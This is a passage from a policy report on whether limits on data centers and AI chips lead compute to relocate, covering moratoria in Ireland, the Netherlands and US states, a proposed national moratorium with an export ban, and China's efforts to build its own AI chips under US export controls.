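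Batam is about as close to Singapore as Johor is but attracted much less data-center development. All of Indonesia had only about 300 megawatts in operation when Johor already had gigawatts planned. Johor's cables can reach Singapore over land, while Batam depends on undersea cables. Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) lists this land connection among Johor's attractions, along with land and cheaper power. To predict where its data centers will go, a government should therefore consider what nearby places can offer as well as how near they are.

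Singapore did not regain all the growth when it lifted its pause on new data centers. Its 2024 plan offered at least 300 megawatts of additional capacity, about two years of growth at the pace before the pause. A cluster ByteDance reportedly planned in Malaysia would have used more than a fifth of that, not counting power for cooling. Much of Johor's growth since 2023 has come from AI projects too big for Singapore under any likely policy, so the pause does not explain that part of the growth.

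### Dublin and Amsterdam

Ireland limited data centers by restricting their connections to the electricity grid. In late 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider a data center's location, and whether it could generate its own power, before offering a connection. EirGrid, which runs the national grid, then indicated that it would not offer data centers new connections around Dublin until about 2028.

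Data-center capacity in Ireland kept growing after the limit because of existing contracts. Data centers there used about 4 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2021 and 6.3 in 2023, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, or an average draw of roughly 460 megawatts before the limit and 720 two years later. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% to 21%. The limit applied to connections that would have come later, so growth over those two years does not show that it failed.

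Some developers responded by planning their own gas-fired power stations instead of leaving. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy allowing new connections for data centers that provide generation or batteries to match their demand. A limit on grid connections can thus change how a data center gets its power without changing where it is, but generating power on site would not get a developer around a cap on chips.

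Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers in July 2019. A year later Amsterdam allowed them again in certain areas, capping growth at about 670 megawatts by 2030. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest campuses everywhere except at two sites in the north, where Google and Microsoft had already built.

Dutch data centers used roughly 2.7 terawatt-hours in 2019 and 3.7 in 2021, or about 310 and 420 megawatts on average. Those national figures include the northern campuses, so they don't show how much Amsterdam lost or where it went. In 2022, Meta dropped a campus planned for Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, after political opposition. It had announced a campus in Spain shortly before, so the Spanish project was not simply the Dutch one relocated.

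Neither Dublin nor Amsterdam provides a usable leakage rate, because demand for cloud services was growing across Europe and companies were already building in the Nordic countries for cheap power and in Madrid and Milan for local customers. A fair estimate would need to compare companies that lost a site in Dublin or Amsterdam with similar companies that did not.

### American limits in 2026

By July 2026, American towns and counties had adopted more than 100 pauses on data centers, and lawmakers in more than 30 states had filed over 300 bills on the subject that year, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Most of the projects these measures block can still go to another county or state without reducing the country's total compute.

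#### New York, Texas and other states

On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused certain state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until a state agency finishes a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Phillips Lytle (2026) notes that the order has no deadline.

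New York's executive order pausing DEC permits for data centers probably displaces little construction. The state had few data centers to begin with (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). Developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections for data centers there by May, more than two thirds of it in 2025, but they often apply in several places and build in one. New York's legislature also passed a stricter bill, which DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes as broader than the order. The bill was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

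Texas has much more data-center demand to displace. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott stopped data centers from advancing toward a grid connection until the state had audited them all. Requests for connections had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, so most of these projects would not have opened on schedule anyway. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts (reported in Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026).

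Texas seems to want better projects rather than fewer. The grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). In November, regulators resumed reviewing the environmental permits that Abbott had also put on hold (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). A developer expecting a delay of a few months has little reason to start again in Malaysia.

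Other states have not paused construction because they want the investment. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause that would have blocked a data center in a town struggling after its mill closed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Maryland's governor proposed new rules in September but no pause (Willis and Wintrode, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*, 2026). That same month, however, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). Analysts expect the Democratic governors elected in November to slow construction further (CBS News, *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, 2026).

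#### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

A national limit would prevent developers from moving data centers to other states. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose one in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. The House bill was still in committee in August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both bills expire when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. Even if a friendlier Congress passed the limit, President Trump could veto it.

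The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any facility that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers facilities above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power per server rack, whatever work they do. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
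- prevent job losses from AI and share its profits with the public
- protect electricity customers, the environment and nearby communities from new data centers
- expressly end the halt.

The halt applies to "upgrading" existing data centers as well as building new ones, but the bill does not define upgrading. If upgrading includes replacing old GPUs with new ones, American compute would stop growing almost at once. Otherwise, companies could keep improving the performance of their existing data centers for years. The difference in compute between these two readings could be larger than any amount that would plausibly relocate.

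### An export ban as an answer to relocation

The bill's sponsors anticipated that companies would move abroad. Section 4 requires the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of AI data center chips, servers and networking equipment to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill demands at home. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

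Section 4 would probably amount to a worldwide ban at first, because few if any governments approve AI products before release, share the industry's profits with the public and impose all the required conditions on data centers. The Commerce Secretary would also have to compare foreign laws with American ones that Congress had not yet written. The text provides no waiver for allies, so Britain and Japan could lose access along with Malaysia.

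A country that did qualify could import American chips while the United States was still waiting for Congress to end its own halt. American companies would then have a strong reason to build there, and the sponsors might not mind, since the country would have the safeguards they want. The Gulf states were willing to drop Chinese partners to get chips, which suggests that such an incentive can change policy. But cutting ties with Huawei is much easier for a government than rewriting its labor, environmental and product law.

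The ban would also need to reach factories abroad, mainly in Taiwan. The bill covers re-exports but does not mention the foreign direct product rule, so the Commerce Department would probably have to use that rule or write a similar one. Governments that accepted the rule to keep chips from the Chinese military may not accept it when it targets their own data centers. European governments defied much weaker American pressure over the Soviet pipeline.

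Other suppliers would gain customers. Buyers in every country without comparable laws would want Huawei's Ascend chips, though Huawei has few to spare. In time, a company outside the United States might also design AI chips without American technology. This would be very hard, but a worldwide ban would make it much more rewarding than the present controls do.

Inside the United States, chipmakers would object even more strongly. With no new data centers at home and almost no permitted buyers abroad, Nvidia would lose most of its data-center sales. Congress would face heavy pressure to exempt allies, and each exemption would reopen a market for displaced chips. Chipmakers might also stockpile some chips in the hope that the ban would end. If it did, part of the missing compute would only have been delayed.

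Section 4 also has a gap, because it bans moving hardware but does not prevent American companies from renting GPUs already abroad. The number of those GPUs would be fixed, so renting them would mostly displace other users. It would increase the total compute in use only if the chips had been idle.

### President Trump's tax on data centers abroad

President Trump, by contrast, wants to keep data centers in the United States so that more are built there. On 20 November 2026, he told reporters that American companies could still build in other countries, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them" and said his administration would block a planned data center in Finland.

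He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress. The administration could act faster through export licenses, as it did when it demanded a share of Nvidia's sales to China. But buyers in close allies such as Finland generally don't need licenses for AI chips.

A tax on American owners would also exempt foreign ones, so if Microsoft gave up a site in Finland, a European cloud company could take it over, buy the GPUs and rent them to Microsoft. The tax would prevent this only if it covered rented computing too. The tax would also conflict with the agreement to send most of the UAE's chips to American companies operating in the country.

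Such a tax would reduce leakage if combined with a halt at home, though Trump opposes any halt. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he praised a bill the Senate had just passed to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. If local opposition keeps blocking projects, the tax would push companies toward the states that still welcome data centers.

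### A worked example of an American limit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American data centers would have installed 30 units of new AI chips next year and the rest of the world 20. The United States then bans new installations but not exports. Chipmakers offer the 30 freed units abroad, where sites have spare power for 12 more. First-year leakage is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, and the other 18 units cannot be installed that year.

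The results for later years depend on how fast foreign sites add power. The first three rows below assume that the limit blocks 30 units every year. The last row assumes that the blocked amount grows 2.5-fold each year, as the world market has recently. Each year's rate ignores chips left over from earlier years.

| Spare foreign power | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 12 units a year | 40% | 40% | 40% |
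| Grows by half each year | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Doubles each year | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Doubles, while blocked chips grow 2.5 times | 40% | 32% | 26% |

The replacement rate would probably be low at first, because foreign construction is still small. If an American halt blocked 10 gigawatts in a year, replacing it would take 50 times the 200 megawatts that the UAE had finished by December 2026. But a long halt would free the transformers, gas turbines and engineers that American projects now compete for. Foreign construction could then speed up considerably, so the outcome in the slow-growth row becomes less likely the longer the halt lasts.

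An export ban affects the 20 units that other countries would have bought anyway, as well as the 30 freed ones. That can make the leakage rate negative. This table covers the first year only:

| Rule added to the American limit | Change abroad | Leakage rate | Change worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +12 | 40% | −18 |
| Tax on American companies' foreign sites | +8 | 27% | −22 |
| Export ban that exempts half the foreign market | −4 | −13% | −34 |
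| Export ban with no exemptions | −20 | −67% | −50 |
| The same ban, with 5 extra units from other suppliers | −15 | −50% | −45 |

For the tax row, we assume that American companies would have used 9 of the 12 units of spare power, and that foreign companies use 5 of those 9 instead. In the row with exemptions, the exempt countries buy their usual 10 units and have power for 6 more. Every other country buys nothing, so installations outside the United States fall by 4.

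The ban with no exemptions cuts the world's new installations to zero, making it the most effective rule in the table. It is also the hardest to keep in force, because every chipmaker, cloud company and foreign government would want it repealed. The ban that exempts half the market would face less opposition and still removes nearly twice as much compute as the limit alone.

### Would a limit hand AI development to other countries?

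Opponents of a limit argue that other countries would build the data centers that the United States does not. The Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe are likelier destinations than China, because American export controls would still keep most of the chips that American data centers would have used out of China. Trump's claim that China would take everything is therefore the weakest version of the argument. American companies would own many of the data centers in the likelier destinations, but the United States would still lose some control, because it can't easily inspect a building in another country or protect it from attacks like Iran's in the Gulf.

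China could still catch up by adding its own chips during a US halt. If the United States started with ten times as much compute and China's doubled every year, a one-year halt would cut the lead to five to one, and a halt of a little over three years would eliminate it. A short pause like New York's, even if it were national, would therefore leave a large lead, while the Sanders bill could last long enough to erase it. This calculation depends heavily on the assumed doubling, which would be difficult without foreign chips.

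Supporters can reply that a limit would slow AI development worldwide, at least for the first few years. In the example without an export ban, the world installs 32 new units instead of 50. But none of the 32 are in the United States, which would otherwise have installed 60% of the 50. Both sides can therefore be right about the effects. Someone who mainly fears what powerful AI could do has reason to care most about the 18-unit reduction, while the location of the other 32 will matter more to those who mainly fear a rival country getting it first.

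The case for a limit would be much stronger if other countries adopted one too. The Sanders bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to support a slowdown on that condition. Section 4 gives many governments a reason to cooperate, because they would lose their chips if they refused. It gives China much less reason, because the United States already denies it the best chips.

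## How an embargoed country builds its own chips

China's smuggled and rented chips come from Nvidia, so the United States can try to track them or cut off the next generation. It has much less control over chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. If China could make enough of its own chips, American export controls would no longer limit its compute. China is far from that point. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and about a third of its chips depend on foreign memory.

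### How lost imports become domestic output

Without an export control, a domestic chipmaker struggles to find customers. Its chips are slower and its software has more bugs, and a cloud company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to help improve either. When a control blocks those purchases, buyers who would never have tried the domestic chip order it in bulk, report its faults and rewrite their software to suit it. The state usually provides money too, because the chipmaker may run losses for years before its factories work well.

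Output then improves with practice. Every silicon wafer has some defects, and a defect usually ruins the die it falls on. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work, called the yield, is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

If a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26% of its 6.65 cm² dies will work, compared with 45% of its 4 cm² dies. If the factory halves its defect rate with practice, those yields rise to 51% and 67%, and it gets nearly twice as many working large dies from the same wafers. These defect rates are hypothetical, but the areas are roughly those of the dies in Huawei's leading AI chips of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to raise its yield.

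These gains stop mattering when the country runs out of an input that it can't make or buy. An AI chip needs both logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and memory. Output is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

- good dies ÷ dies per chip
- memory available ÷ memory per chip

A country with enough dies for a million chips but enough memory for only 300,000 can finish 300,000. Doubling its yield would add nothing.

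### Four earlier attempts

#### Soviet copies of IBM mainframes

CoCom restricted sales of large Western computers to the Soviet bloc. In the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided to base its next family of computers on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. A machine that accepted IBM's instructions could run the many programs already written for the System/360. The first Soviet-bloc versions, called Ryad computers, appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/370. Copies of the System/370 followed later in the decade.

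The bloc built thousands of usable computers this way but stayed years behind IBM. Soviet engineers could take an IBM machine apart, but that did not teach them how IBM made its circuits and disk drives reliably in large numbers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how the Bucy Report of 1976 led the Defense Department to focus more on protecting design and manufacturing methods than on protecting finished products.

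Soviet computer factories had state money and guaranteed buyers, but the buyers had little power over them. Planners decided who got which computer, and a user whose disk drive kept failing could not switch to another maker. Chinese AI companies are more demanding customers for Huawei because they can also buy from other Chinese chip designers, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

#### India's PARAM

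In the late 1980s, the United States let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, under strict conditions, but India could not get approval for a second one at the Indian Institute of Science. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, giving it three years and about 300 million rupees to build an alternative. The center completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

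The first PARAM linked 64 transputers, British chips designed to work in parallel, and later models used processors from Intel, Sun and IBM. India had replaced the American system design with its own but still imported the processors, the hardest part to make. It could do this because export controls were much stricter on complete supercomputers than on the processors inside PARAM.

Current US controls cover the AI chip itself, so China can't simply build better systems around Nvidia's best GPUs. Huawei instead builds systems around its own weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix links 384 of them, and Epoch AI expects a version with 8,192 in late 2026. Larger systems need more power and better software because data has to cross more of the network between chips.

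#### Sunway TaihuLight

In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer then the fastest in the world. American officials linked Chinese supercomputing centers to nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with 40,960 processors designed in China. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test.

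The refusal can't have started the TaihuLight project, which is often cited as an example of an export control backfiring. Designing a processor and building a machine of that size takes years, and China had already opened a supercomputer with an earlier Sunway processor in 2011. The refusal may still have brought the project more money and attention.

Tianhe-2 shows the effects of the U.S. refusal more clearly. The refusal gave China a reason to replace Intel's part, and the machine's engineers had to develop their own accelerator chip. This delayed the upgraded machine, which entered the ranking in 2018, about three years after the planned upgrade.

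TaihuLight was also much better at arithmetic than at moving data. On a test that relies heavily on memory, as many scientific programs do, it reached less than 1% of its peak speed. Memory is a problem for Huawei's AI chips as well.

#### South Korea's chip materials

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan began requiring a license for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, which are used to make chips and displays. Japan kept approving shipments, so South Korean chip factories never had to stop.

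The South Korean government announced 7.8 trillion won of research spending over seven years on materials, parts and equipment. Samsung and SK hynix could test local products on their own production lines. Korean companies replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride, imports of which fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist was harder to replace, and most of South Korea's imports of it still came from Japan when Tokyo lifted its export controls in 2023.

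Japanese companies supplied some of the replacement materials from plants outside Japan. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo expanded its photoresist production in South Korea, and Samsung bought photoresist from a Belgian plant partly owned by Japan's JSR. Japan lost exports and some production, while South Korea kept access to Japanese expertise.

China has less scope for this kind of relocation. American law would still cover Nvidia's GPUs even if the company made them in another country, and ASML can't open a factory in Shanghai to avoid Dutch controls. South Korea also had willing suppliers in the United States and Europe, while China faces restrictions from several governments.

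### What a 2007 control did to Chinese firms

None of these cases has a good comparison group. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, got one from a June 2007 BIS rule. The rule required a license to send certain civilian goods to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use.

BIS had published a draft list a year earlier, covering 77 product categories in customs statistics. After companies objected, it reviewed each product's military value, the size of American exports and whether other countries also sold it. It then removed 18 categories and controlled the other 59. Liu and colleagues compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Their estimate of the rule's effect is:

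(change after 2007 at firms that had imported controlled goods) − (change at firms that had imported only the excluded goods)

The calculation also allows for lasting differences between firms and for local conditions in each year. It covers more than 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
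| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The increase for all patents is smaller than for either kind separately because each row is a separate estimate.

Total imports fell by more than half, so other countries did not make up for the lost American goods. Imports from countries other than the United States seem to have fallen too, possibly because the rule also covered re-exports of American goods from third countries. Some buyers may also have switched to Chinese products.

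Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also responded, increasing their patent applications in related technologies by 361%, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or about 90 a year across all 1,321 suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so their sample may favor firms that did well after the rule.

#### How firm the results are

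The evidence is strongest for patents in the controlled technologies, where the increase remains statistically significant in two checks. In the first, which matches similar firms more closely, the increase in R&D spending loses significance. In the second, which uses another method that needs complete data for every firm, the increase in total patents loses significance.

The products BIS kept under control tended to be more useful to China's military and harder to buy elsewhere than the 18 it excluded, so the Chinese government also had more reason to support firms working on them. The government had adopted a 15-year science plan in 2006 that included chips among its priorities. Liu and colleagues account for state ownership, tariffs and market concentration, but subsidies for particular technologies could still explain part of the increase.

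Patents also do not show that a product works, that a factory can make it cheaply, or that it is as good as the import it replaces. Chinese local governments also rewarded firms for filing patents in those years. Liu and colleagues find that granted patents increased too, which makes worthless applications and simple copying less likely explanations for the increase. They leave open whether the research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. A country's firms could file far more patents on memory and still make too little of it for the country's AI chips.

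### Smaller firms that do more research

Being put on the US Entity List makes Chinese firms much smaller but rarely closes them. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares listed firms with others using financial records from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, but had no significant effect on solvency. The paper also reviews several studies in which listed firms did more research or filed more patents. A firm can shrink and still do more research, since losing foreign parts hurts its sales and gives it a reason to develop replacements.

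Lost revenue may overstate the damage because listed firms may move business to new companies, which Albertson and colleagues can't systematically track. When Huawei sold Honor, for example, Huawei's revenue shrank, but Honor kept making phones.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), finds that investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. When the United States put a Chinese firm under export restrictions, the share prices of its Chinese suppliers rose. The draft also cites earlier research which found that sanctions on the sectors a Chinese firm's technology builds on reduced its innovation, productivity and profits, while sanctions on the sectors that build on its technology increased them. This fits the AI chip industry, where the ban on Nvidia's best GPUs sends customers to Huawei while the controls on chipmaking tools hold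 back Huawei's production.

### Chinese AI chips in late 2026

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger, with Huawei's chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. China's total output is higher than Huawei's because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies also produce AI chips.

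The mix of memory in Huawei's chips shows how far it still depends on other countries:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These are Epoch AI's central estimates, and the exact mix is uncertain. The 910C also contained logic dies from TSMC, according to a teardown. A leakage rate that treats every Ascend chip as domestic production therefore counts some stockpiling and diversion as domestic.

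#### Fabrication and memory

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to make the finest patterns with repeated exposures. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next GPUs fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted its export in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

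The longer-term forecast looks better for China. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but at least four times the total compute ChinaTalk estimates China has access to now. The controls could still be working in 2030 if their goal is to keep the United States ahead, but they could fail much sooner if it is to keep China below a fixed amount of compute.

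#### Performance

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, though its memory is about as fast. Huawei plans to nearly match Nvidia's B200 with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

Huawei has also fallen behind on arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's Ascend 910B was a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 but also cost a third as much. In the newer comparison, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, assuming that Huawei charges $20,000 for the 950DT. The two chips are about equal per dollar for work limited by memory speed.

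#### Training and running models on Ascend

Ascend chips have worked better for running models than for training them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so it exposes weaknesses in the network and software that matter less when a few chips run a model to answer a user's question.

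By December 2026, DeepSeek was using Ascend 950 chips for a substantial share of the live traffic to its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Large-scale training on Chinese chips is also advancing. The delivery company Meituan has reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. The failed R2 run is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers can do now.

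Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, but each large project also helps Huawei improve, because developers who push the chips to their limits find faults that it can fix. Chinese developers have also learned to train models with less computation, which makes weak chips more useful.

#### Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives for SpaceX's data center in Memphis.

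Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, at 2.1 kilowatts (170 megawatts in total) compared with 0.85. The cost per H100-equivalent differs by a similar ratio, at about $79,000 compared with $32,000. China can build power stations quickly, so it can tolerate inefficient chips better than most countries, but extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

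Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capacity from satellite images of buildings and cooling towers, company statements, and local reports on how full the server racks are. It expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, while Colossus 2 should pass 1.8 million a year earlier. Even if the estimate for Horinger is well off, it would still be far smaller than Colossus 2.

### Did the controls cause this growth?

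China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chip sales to it in October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014. In 2015, its industrial plan Made in China 2025 set a target of making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei launched its first large AI training chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019.

These plans had limited success while foreign chips were easy to buy. In 2021, factories in China supplied about a sixth of the chips the country used, according to the research firm IC Insights, and foreign companies owned many of those factories. Chinese internet companies could buy Nvidia's GPUs, which were better than Chinese chips and worked with their existing software. The export controls gave these companies a reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips, which the government plans had not done.

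The controls also made Ascend chips harder to produce. TSMC made the Ascend 910 until an American rule stopped it from supplying Huawei in 2020, and later rules restricted memory and chipmaking tools. Without any controls, Huawei would probably have had much better suppliers, though fewer customers would have been willing to buy its chips.

Whether the controls raised or lowered Huawei's output depends on which of these effects was larger. Huawei's output in 2026 is estimated at 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the other inputs in this example are hypothetical. Suppose Huawei could have made 1.5 million with full access to TSMC and foreign memory. If Chinese buyers had wanted only 400,000 of them, the controls raised its output by 480,000. If buyers had wanted 1.2 million, the controls lowered it by 320,000.

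The first possibility seems more likely, because Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can. Blocking finished GPUs helps Huawei find customers, while blocking memory and chipmaking tools limits how many it can supply. The claim that controls built China's chip industry is therefore fairly persuasive for controls on GPUs but weak for controls on memory and tools.

### Should the United States sell China older chips?

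Some people in the chip industry want the United States to use this difference by selling China chips that are good enough to keep it from switching to Huawei. Liu and colleagues quote René Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, who has warned that restrictions force "other ecosystems to grow up". Like rental, these sales would keep Chinese developers on CUDA instead of Huawei's software. Huawei would also earn less, and the United States could withhold its newest chips and threaten to stop selling the older ones.

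The obvious drawback of allowing sales is that China gets more compute right away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

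#### The January 2026 rule

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced on 15 January 2026 made such sales possible. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions:

- Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number of the same chip shipped to American customers.
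- Exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Buyers must screen their own customers, and applicants must list remote users from China and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before export.

Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China must first pass through the United States for testing. The US government collects its 25% payment as a tariff when the chips enter the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

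The volume limit makes the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario hard to reach. To sell three million H200s to China, Nvidia would have to ship six million to American customers, which is more than the total number of AI chips it is estimated to produce in 2026. But a much smaller sale could still matter, since even 500,000 H200s would equal more than half of Huawei's output for the year.

#### Beijing's response

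The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Beijing then began to let in some Nvidia H200s. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. Officials reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

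James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had an American allowance of up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. The American rule, however, keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want the chips in other countries. Hong Kong may have been a way to satisfy both governments, because the United States treats it as part of China for export controls, but it is outside the mainland's customs border.

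About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That would be more than two thirds of Huawei's annual output. But Nvidia's Hopper sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 for each of those chips. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not recorded most of the chips as sales.

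Chinese companies wanted more chips than Beijing allowed in. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November without giving a reason. Beijing's import limits are one possible explanation, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) points to growing scrutiny of the company's sales to China.

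#### Would older chips slow Huawei down?

Selling China older chips would do little to reduce Huawei's production in 2026, because memory limits its output more than demand does. If ByteDance bought H200s instead of Ascends, another Chinese company would probably take the Ascends. China would end up with the H200s as well as nearly all the chips Huawei could make.

The effect on software is a better argument for selling, but Beijing can limit that effect by allowing H200s only for training and reserving the rest of the market for domestic chips. China would then get the foreign chips it needs most, and Huawei would lose few customers.

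China may still depend on Nvidia despite Beijing's limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with US controls, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing allows those orders, many Chinese developers will keep using CUDA whether or not the United States allows H200 sales.

Older American chips could hurt Huawei more once Chinese factories make enough memory, because losing orders would then reduce its production. But by then, the Chinese government would find it easier to keep the American chips out.

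## How economies short of compute manage with less

A Chinese developer that can't buy, rent or smuggle enough good chips has to get more out of the ones it has. Apart from stockpiling, the ways of doing this add no compute, so they don't raise the leakage rate, but they can reduce how much the missing compute matters.

### Stockpiling

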